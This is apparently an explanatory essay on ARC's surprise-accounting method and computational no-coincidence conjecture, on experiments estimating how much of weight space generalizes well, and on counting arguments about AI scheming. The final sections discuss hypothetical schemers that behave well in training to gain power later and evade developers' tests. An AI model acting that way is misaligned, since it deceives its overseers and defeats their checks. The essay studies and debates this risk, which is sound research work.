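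The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate, and in the seven later pairs either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The two halves therefore start from opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each of the three layers, so the two inputs to the final gate have a correlation of −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves only slightly more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. The total is about 107.17 bits.

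In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits to the explanation. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, and nothing remains to be explained.

| Pattern noticed | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits left | Total |
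|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates as well | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Full mirror pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Counting the bits in the explanation itself prevents anyone from lowering the total by tailoring a hypothesis to the result. A table listing all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 bits, so it would be no better than having no explanation. ARC accepts such a table as good enough when no explanation uses fewer bits, for example when a network has memorized facts. The best explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect to do no better than treating its outputs as random.

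### When to stop looking

ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the fact. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it to make the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR gate. Among circuits with this layout, one in 2^23 has the full mirror pattern. The construction therefore applied 23 bits of optimization, which equals the total surprise for the best explanation in the table.

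A match doesn't prove that no other explanation needs fewer bits. ARC allowed that its construction might be accidentally redundant, and it is, slightly. The formula (x OR y) OR (NOT x AND NOT y) is always TRUE, but so is (x OR y) OR (NOT x OR NOT y). Of the four ways to fill the two inner gates, only a pair of ANDs fails. Likewise, given the pattern of NOT gates in ARC's circuit, three of the four choices would work for each of its seven pairs of gates. Noticing only that a pair is one of the three that work adds log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, instead of 1, so the total drops to about 18.9 bits.

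The comparison works for selection as well as for design. If a team does twenty training runs and reports the best, it has applied log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of selection. A success that had a 5% chance in each run also has 4.3 bits of surprise, so the selection accounts for all of it. The optimization in a long training run is harder to count. To keep track of it, ARC expects to have to build its explanations while the model trains.

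People also select when they search many possible statements for a surprising one. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, corrects for this by comparing a fact's surprise with the number of bits needed to specify it. There are 2^10, or 1,024, statements that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no further explanation. A statement with a 1% chance of being true carries 6.6 bits of surprise, which is less than the 10 bits needed to specify it. A hundred coin tosses that all land heads need an explanation by this test, because the result carries 100 bits of surprise and "all heads" takes far fewer bits to specify, while a jumbled sequence takes about 100 bits to specify and carries the same surprise.

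Hilton hopes this can replace mathematical taste in deciding which coincidences are outrageous. The same correction applies when someone picks a benchmark task after seeing the results. It still requires an agreed language for specifying statements. The final wording may also understate how widely a person searched if they tried one idea after another.

### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why they believe such statements. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, that fact would carry nearly 800 bits of surprise relative to random digits, and it takes only a short sentence to state. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that if an "apparently outrageous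 coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good informal account of why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The principle also differs from the assumption that observed patterns will continue. If 3s were unusually common among a number's digits, the reason might imply that the excess would stop after a million digits.

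ARC wanted a version precise enough to be true or false. Its conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all possible strings, each of these has a probability of 2^-n of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is therefore roughly

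(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n)

For n = 10 the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand of them to give outputs ending in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns final zeros into final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short hint can point this structure out. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice and runs in time at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. The program would accept every circuit with property P when given suitable advice of polynomial length, but would reject 99% of random reversible circuits whatever the advice.

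The program is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only about one matching output is then expected by chance, so the probability of property P rises from e^(-2^n) to about 1/e, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for the program to accept the circuit, even though the circuit may lack the property. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's researchers think that NP = coNP is false but believe their weaker conjecture.

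ARC sees a trained network's low loss as the same kind of fact, since the network fits its training data far better than a network with random weights would. If surprising mathematical facts always have reasons, something about the structure of the weights must account for the low loss. Gradient descent did lower the loss, but saying so is like saying that the circuit outputs TRUE because ARC built it to, which describes how the circuit came about without identifying the mirror pattern. ARC hopes to use structural explanations, which humans may not be able to read, to estimate how often a model would behave dangerously in untested situations.

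### Attempts to settle the conjecture

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. In a note on the repost of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes its belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for its research and says it has not worked on the conjecture directly for a while. It had earlier proved a similar principle for the number of triangles in random graphs, but concluded that these graphs were too simple for the result to be informative. Neyman, an ARC researcher, reports that small reversible circuits with the property turned out to have very obvious structure. This fits the conjecture, but a large circuit has many more places where a reason could go unnoticed.

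The conjecture remains open. In March 2025 the LessWrong post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. The share of circuits without property P that the checking program rejects, whatever advice it gets, could be raised from 99% to any figure below 100%, though the program might become far slower. The post's author takes this as some evidence against the conjecture and is inclined to think it false. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger version also seems plausible and doubted whether the extra assumption holds. A refutation would be hard to find because it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem in computer science. Awestover's informal notes, *refuting NCP*, contain several candidate counterexamples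 based on random circuits and logical formulas, with a later remark that they "don't count."

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) posed the question for neural networks. The property they considered is that a network with several outputs gives at least one positive output for every possible input. The question makes sense only if random networks behave somewhat like random functions, and some do not, because they give nearly the same output for every input. Whether this happens depends on the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages zero over a bell curve. The widely used ReLU function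 does not meet this condition, but it does after a suitable constant is subtracted.

This result helps frame the question but does not answer it, as Aaronson explains in *Theory and AI Alignment*. He is skeptical of the conjecture because he suspects that a network with the unlikely property may typically have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason." Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, an explanation of its behavior could exist and still be impossible to find from the finished weights. ARC takes this problem seriously, so it plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

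A former ARC researcher argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some things a network does have no real explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its data, and no analysis of the weights could derive that fact from anything deeper. A 2026 reply from ARC accepts such facts about the data as given but holds that everything purely computational has an explanation. It adds that answering a very specific question, one that takes n bits to ask, may require n further bits of advice, which is close to Hilton's correction. These claims are bolder than those ARC made in 2025, yet ARC's 2026 overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag."

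### The choice of reference class

The main objection to surprise accounting is that the number of bits depends on what else could have happened. ARC counted 1 bit for the final OR gate because it assumed the gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. There are sixteen possible gates with two inputs, and if all were equally likely, the OR would count as 4 bits.

The starting figure of 256 bits is even more sensitive to this choice, because it treats the outputs as independent coin tosses. The shorter explanation implies that at least one in 2^19 random circuits with this layout always outputs TRUE, so relative to those circuits the fact carried at most 19 bits of surprise to begin with. The estimate e^(-2^n) has the same weakness, because it treats reversible circuits as random shufflings. ARC acknowledges that the actual share of reversible circuits with property P is much higher.

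Hilton concedes that ARC's choice of gates was somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. ARC would like to allow explanations that use several reference classes, or even subjective ones that match no exact distribution. He wrote that ARC was preparing a paper on these issues but that the core problem remained unresolved.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice, that of the programming language used to write descriptions. But Kolmogorov proved that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, though it could exceed the 23 bits of a lottery ticket. The theorem does not help in choosing the distribution P. A trained network's low loss can carry an enormous number of bits if P describes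 random weights, but almost none if P describes repeated runs of a training procedure that nearly always reaches that loss.

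## Experiments that sample network weights at random

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. Suppose someone sets all of them by chance, using the same distribution that supplies the random starting weights for training. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose put the probability of getting a network that behaves like the trained model at about

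1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

This is 1 in a number with 360 million zeros, or about 1.2 billion bits of surprise. "Behaves like" means that the two networks' predictions of text differ on average by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

This figure is almost useless on its own. It comes to about 12 decimal digits per weight, so it mainly reflects how many weights the model has. Comparing the figures for two networks with the same number of weights is more informative.

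### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and pick a random direction in weight space. They move in that direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by 0.01 nats, and record the distance. For Pythia they did this in 1,000 directions. The region inside the boundary contains networks that behave almost identically, and its size is the trained network's local volume. For a region whose boundary lies at distance r in a given direction, ordinary geometry in n dimensions gives

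volume = constant × average of r^n over all directions

When n is 31 million, a direction in which the boundary is farther away by one part in 100,000 counts more than 10^134 times as much as the others. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the few directions in which the boundary is farthest away, and a sample of a thousand random directions will almost certainly miss them.

As a result, a typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because the estimates are correct on average and cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overshooting by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The estimates are therefore lower bounds in practice, and the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose obtained larger estimates by sampling more often in directions where the network's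 behavior changes slowly, and correcting for the uneven sampling. They do not know how far the true volume exceeds their estimates.

In some directions the region has no boundary. If a pixel is blank in every test image, for example, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the results. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure each region's volume as its probability under the distribution of starting weights, which keeps the total finite. Their estimate leaves out networks elsewhere in weight space that behave in the same way, such as copies made by reordering the neurons in a layer.

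### Networks trained to generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. They trained a second, "poisoned" version with an extra term in the loss function that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fit its training data but did worse on new images, and its local volume was smaller than the normal network's.

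The difference appeared only late in training. For roughly the first 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so Scherlis and Belrose think the poison was at first just slowing the network's learning. A larger volume is therefore a sign of better generalization only when comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well.

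The comparison is uncertain because both volumes are lower bounds, and the estimate could fall further below the true volume for one network than for the other. The order was the same with and without the improved sampling, however. The result also may not apply to ordinary runs that happen to generalize a little worse, because a network trained to fail is an unusual case.

Still, the result fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the space. Whether this would explain the success of gradient descent depends on how gradient descent chooses among those weights. For any two regions A and B of weights that fit the data, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending in one rather than the other as a product:

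P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density is how much more often training ends in a region than expected from the region's volume. If all regions have the same density, training is like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, and the architecture is responsible for all the generalization beyond what the data determine. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that this is exactly true of real networks, but they find it reasonable that volume matters more than density.

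### From weights to functions

Some behaviors can occupy more volume in weight space than others because different weights often compute the same function. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and outputs TRUE when ax + by + c is above zero. If a, b and c can each be only +1 or −1, there are eight settings. Three of them give FALSE for every input, and the other five give five different functions. The remaining ten of the 16 possible functions, including "exactly one input is on", never occur. A setting picked at random therefore gives the constant FALSE with probability 3/8, compared with 1/16 if all 16 functions were equally likely.

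In 2018 Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported a similar bias in real network designs. Random weights are exponentially more likely to give simple functions (those with low Kolmogorov complexity) than complicated ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their share of weight space. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones and recorded its answers on 100 other images. Each list of 100 answers counted as one function, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions fit the training data. They ran stochastic gradient descent a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each function came up.

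Nobody could find a network that fits 10,000 images by drawing weights at random, so Mingard and colleagues instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. Gradient descent and the Gaussian process produced 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the gradient descent runs and 99.96% of the samples. The two methods' probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Gradient descent made slightly more errors on average, 1.88% compared with 1.61%.

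The agreement is less surprising than it sounds when described as 913 functions out of 10^30. Only 166,751 of the possible lists contain three errors or fewer, and two methods that each get about 98% right will mostly produce lists from that group. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the error rate for each image is enough to predict how often a whole list comes up. The two methods therefore agree largely because they tend to get the same images wrong. This is still good evidence that gradient descent had little influence of its own on which functions were learned in this experiment, provided that the infinitely wide model is a fair substitute for real networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this model does not apply to networks of practical width.

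### Guess and Check

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues tested networks of finite width by drawing random weights until a network fitted all the training examples, a method they called Guess and Check. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent to a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture, and they proposed the volume hypothesis to explain it.

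Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small networks per method, each fitted to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's settings, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. But Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights from an unusually wide range. This made the outputs so large that once a network had classified every training image correctly, the loss was tiny, the gradients almost vanished, and training in effect stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent kept moving the boundary between the two digits away from the training images, and its average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because scaling a layer's weights up or down does not change how these networks classify an image.

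Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks that Guess and Check had found. This improved nearly all of the networks, even though they already made no training errors. At least with so few examples, networks as good as those from gradient descent fill only a small part of the weight space that fits the data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis.

The training sets were kept small because guessing weights that fit even a few images can take a huge number of draws. If all labelings were equally likely, a random network would fit 32 images in two categories, the largest set tried, about once in 4.3 billion draws.

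### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the shape of the networks. Adding neurons to each layer improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected Guess and Check. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse, and gradient descent either got worse too or stayed the same. They caution that deeper networks may do better when there is more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies width and depth mathematically in a simplified problem. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries, which is possible if the table has a simple structure. In a table of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. The "network" is a product of several matrices of random weights, sometimes with an activation function between them.

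Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a class of activation functions that doesn't include the common ReLU, Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices become wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. A very wide product behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. Gradient descent provably succeeds in some of these cases. Depth has the opposite effect. When the hidden table has rank one and there is no activation function, the probability that Guess and Check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of matrices, because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one.

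These theorems show that neither side can be right about all networks. They contain unspecified constants, so they don't give the width or depth at which the effects become large. But in experiments with five-by-five tables, Alexander and colleagues observed the predicted trends, including with an activation function that the theorems don't cover.

### Larger training sets

Physicists can estimate the size of a rare region without relying on random samples to land in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, treated each weight as a particle and used such a method to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. The first version of their paper covers networks with up to a million weights. According to the version published in April 2026, the typical network at a low training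 loss generally performs better on test data than those that stochastic gradient descent finds, especially when the layers are narrow. This supports the volume hypothesis and goes further than Chiang, who claimed only that the two kinds of network were similar. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found the same in a small network, and the typical solution improved as the network became deeper.

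Even if good solutions fill most of the space, gradient descent may take a long time to reach them. In grokking, for example, a network memorizes its training examples but starts to do well on new ones only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by members of Yang's group, compares this to cooling molten glass so fast that it sets before its atoms can settle into order. Good solutions fill far more of the space than bad ones in these tasks, but *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that a standard version of gradient descent stays for a long time in the small region where networks generalize badly.

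Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used tiny training sets while Yang and colleagues had used large ones, so they tried training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used the small binary network described earlier and two larger ones of the same kind. Their program moved through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and kept a score for every combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raised its score, and the program tended to reject moves towards combinations with higher scores. Common combinations therefore built up high scores until the program visited all combinations about equally often. At that point, the scores showed how many networks had each combination. Each estimate with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

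The table gives the percentage of new images that the basic network classified correctly. "Random" means the typical network among those that fit the training data, and "Gradient" means a network trained by gradient descent using all the training images at each step. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures in ten categories.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient | Gap | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient | Gap |
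|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. They think this resolves the conflict between the earlier experiments. The gap did shrink between 30 and 300 images for all three network designs and both image collections. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in five of six cases with full gradient descent, but grew slightly in three of six with small batches.

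For digits, whether the gap narrowed also depends on how it is measured. The typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained by gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative gap grew. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was more accurate in every comparison, and its lead was still at least five percentage points with 600 images. The proposed resolution is plausible, but it assumes that the gap keeps closing with larger training sets, which Yang and colleagues studied using different networks and a different sampling method.

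The effect of network width is still unclear. Wider networks did slightly better under random sampling in five of the six comparisons by Pakman and colleagues, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attributed this difference to the particular networks and data. Alexander and colleagues had proved that width is harmful in the problem they studied.

### From probability to sample size

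The probability of guessing a function also limits how many examples someone needs to learn it. Suppose that one function, the target, is always correct, and that a random draw of the weights produces it with probability p. Guess and Check will need at most 1/p draws on average, because the target always passes the check. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes m randomly chosen examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. It follows that

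P(the accepted network is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs) ≤ (1 − ε)^m / p

The same bound applies to someone who has a list of 1/p hypotheses and picks any one that fits the examples. Guess and Check therefore behaves as if it were choosing among about 1/p hypotheses, no matter how many weights the network has. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

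If the target has a probability of one in a million per draw, 175 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the accepted network is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. If the probability is one in a trillion, 306 are enough, because the number of examples depends on the probability only through its logarithm. If only one of the 2^75,958 settings of Pakman's basic network produced the target, the bound would require about 500,000 images. Yet typical networks that fit 600 images do well on new digits, which suggests that good functions correspond to a great many settings.

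A proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It shows that in wide networks, a disproportionately large part of weight space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. If a narrow network can do a task, a wide one may therefore need far fewer examples than its number of weights suggests.

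### What volume can explain

All of these experiments used small networks on simple tasks. Classifying digits, photographs and film reviews is very different from what current language models do, and binary weights differ from the finely graded weights in ordinary networks. Scherlis and Belrose studied a language model, but they measured the region of weight space around a single trained network and did not sample the alternatives. Applying these results to arguments about the goals of advanced AI therefore requires a lot of extrapolation.

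Pakman and colleagues also object in principle that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined." Whether a network generalizes well depends on the test data. If someone changed the correct answers for the test images, every region of weight space would keep its volume, but networks that had counted as good would now count as bad. Saying that good solutions fill most of the space just restates the fact that needed explaining, which is that most networks that fit the training data also do well on new data.

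The objection does not apply to the claim that gradient descent finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Experiments can refute that claim, and it fails for very small training sets. But the objection does mean that the large volume of good solutions still needs an explanation. Pakman and colleagues think the explanation is simplicity bias, which researchers can measure in a network before choosing any task. If so, good solutions take up more volume when the task has a simple answer.

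Learning requires some such bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner who treats all functions as equally probable learns nothing about new inputs, however many examples it sees, because equally many of the functions that fit the examples give each possible answer. They also warn that any preference among functions counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language. An explanation that appeals to simplicity therefore needs a measure of it that doesn't depend on which functions turned out well. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the share of test images that it would put in the other category after a small change to the image. Functions with a low share tended to fill more of weight space and make fewer errors.

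A bias towards simplicity helps only if the task is simple in the same way. The deep products that Alexander and colleagues studied are nearly always close to rank one. Guess and Check succeeded with them because the hidden table also had rank one. If the rows of the table had been unrelated, the same bias would have favored wrong answers.

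## Arguments from the number of possible AI goals

To find out whether a network reads digits well, researchers show it new digits. They have no comparably simple test for what an advanced AI system will pursue, so some writers argue from the number of goals it could have. A counting argument infers that an outcome class is likely because it has more members than its rival. The version about AI goals runs as follows:

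1. Many different goals would lead an AI system to behave well during training.
2. Few of those goals are ones that its developers intended.
3. Nothing in the training process favors the intended goals over the others.
4. The finished system will therefore probably have a goal that nobody intended.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines developers who reward a system for collecting gold coins, when every gold object in the training data is a coin. The goals "get gold coins" and "get gold things" then earn the same reward. Few people deny that such alternative goals exist, but they disagree about whether training favors the goals that developers want.

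### All possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing about the size of this space of possibilities by 2008. That year he considered every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, and wrote that any claim about what all such minds have in common has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the idea through Yudkowsky's later work. On its own, the 2008 argument refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, because one possible counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build an unkind one.

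In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them, would do nothing that we would find worthwhile. It was unlikely to hit on suitable preferences by accident. This claim about probability is plausible, but it covers only goals drawn at random. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, drops that restriction and calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained." The book's website explains that there are many ways to perform well in training. But a large number of alternatives can't support a claim about every training method without a reason why no method could favor the few goals that people want.

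Gyges thinks that MIRI's case has always rested on the number of possible AI goals, but that may be too simple. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. If true, this would be a reason to expect training to fail with goals in particular. Gyges considers Yudkowsky's argument better but still a counting argument, because it relies on the "unbounded degrees of freedom" that goals have.

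### Counting only the models that do well in training

Carlsmith makes a narrower argument about scheming. He defines a schemer as an AI system that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It must also care about what happens after the episode, which is the period over which training rewards its behavior.

If performing well is a good way for such a system to gain power, then a system that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a reason to behave well now, and so does one that wants staples or happiness. A system that isn't scheming needs a goal tied much more closely to the reward. It has to want gold coins, something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself. So among the possible models that earn high reward, schemers outnumber non-schemers. The conclusion of what Carlsmith calls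 the strict counting argument is that, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. He doesn't rely on the strict version, because gradient descent may favor one kind of model even if few possible models are of that kind. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so without some further account of why training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled." He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained by the standard methods of 2023 on long real-world tasks. He says this is a gut estimate.

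However many goals could motivate scheming, it can't be more likely than a condition that all schemers share. If there is a 30% chance that a system would see good behavior in training as a route to power, the probability of scheming is at most 30%, whether a thousand goals would motivate it or a trillion. Carlsmith has doubts about this condition. Training might keep changing a system's goals even while it behaves well, in which case good behavior would not protect them.

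He uses restaurants to illustrate a related problem. If ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants are scattered within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest one is probably Chinese. If all the Chinese restaurants are in the same neighborhood, their number matters much less. Schemers may be similarly grouped, because a model whose goals concern only the current episode has to acquire longer-term goals before it can become any kind of schemer. If gradient descent rarely makes that change, it will rarely produce a schemer, however many kinds are possible.

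### Losing a lottery

The reply that every particular outcome is improbable doesn't answer the counting argument, because the argument's conclusion is about a class of outcomes. In a lottery that draws one of a million tickets, each ticket has the same chance, but anyone who holds a single ticket should still expect to lose, because 999,999 of the possible draws are losing ones. Misalignment corresponds to losing, since it too can happen in a great many ways.

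The reasoning works for lotteries because the organizers give every ticket an equal chance. If an employee has fixed the draw, counting the losing tickets does not help predict the winner. An effective objection to the counting argument must therefore address the probabilities that training gives to different goals.

### The same reasoning about overfitting

Nora Belrose, who later worked on the local volume estimates described earlier, made such an objection with Quintin Pope in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They applied the strict argument to a question with a known answer, which is whether trained networks overfit, meaning that they fit their training data but fail on new data. To generalize, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than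 to generalize, so by the strict argument we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. The share of these that also get most other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but working with logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this task nevertheless generalize.

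Networks can represent bad solutions, so an inability to do so isn't the reason either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues poisoned networks as described earlier, by rewarding failure on held-out data. The resulting networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, while normally trained networks reached 98.5% accuracy. Many of these bad solutions lay close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary gradient descent didn't end at them.

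Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails in the same way. There also seem to be lots of ways to overfit, and many researchers once expected large networks to do so. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less."

Their comparison refutes the inference from "more functions" to "more likely", but it doesn't justify the 0.1%. Discarding a bad argument for scheming leaves whatever probability the other considerations support, and a figure as low as 0.1% needs its own evidence. The AI Optimists essay briefly offers some. It describes deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. It adds that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response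 to a subtle cue that it can escape. Both considerations are sensible, but neither comes close to measuring how often training produces schemers. The first also applies less to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that model doesn't have to fit the whole chain into one pass through the network.

### Whether the failure carries over to goals

Carlsmith's response to the essay builds on his restaurant example. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91% if all the restaurants are equally likely, and 33% if all three cuisines are. It would be odd to be confident that he did not eat Chinese food.

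We then learn that the town also has a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. Based on the counts, we would have expected him to see a movie. That expectation was reasonable before we knew he liked golf, and his liking golf tells us little about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that gradient descent avoids overfitting needn't be strong evidence against scheming. It would be stronger evidence if someone identified the property that gradient descent selects for and showed that schemers lack it. Behaving the same way on new inputs as in training isn't obviously such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

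Overfitting and scheming, however, are more closely related than golf and dinner. Both concern what a trained network does on inputs that its training didn't cover, and the same procedure determines that behavior. So if counting arguments generally fail for overfitting, that is some evidence, though not decisive evidence, that they fail for scheming.

Another reply is that overfitting was a real problem until researchers found ways to avoid it. On this view, people who expected early networks to overfit were often right, and anyone facing the problem of scheming today is in their position. The sampling experiments partly undercut this reply, because random weights that fit the training images can also do well on new ones without the help of a training method, although people did choose the network's design. However, scheming would be harder to fix by trial and error than overfitting was.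 A researcher whose network overfits sees poor scores on held-out data and can try something else, but a successful schemer does well on the tests that its developers would use to find the problem.

### The principle of indifference

AI Optimists traces the mistake in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle gives the right answers for dice, but only because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. A falling die could in theory come to rest at any angle, and if all angles were equally likely, dice would often end up balanced on a corner.

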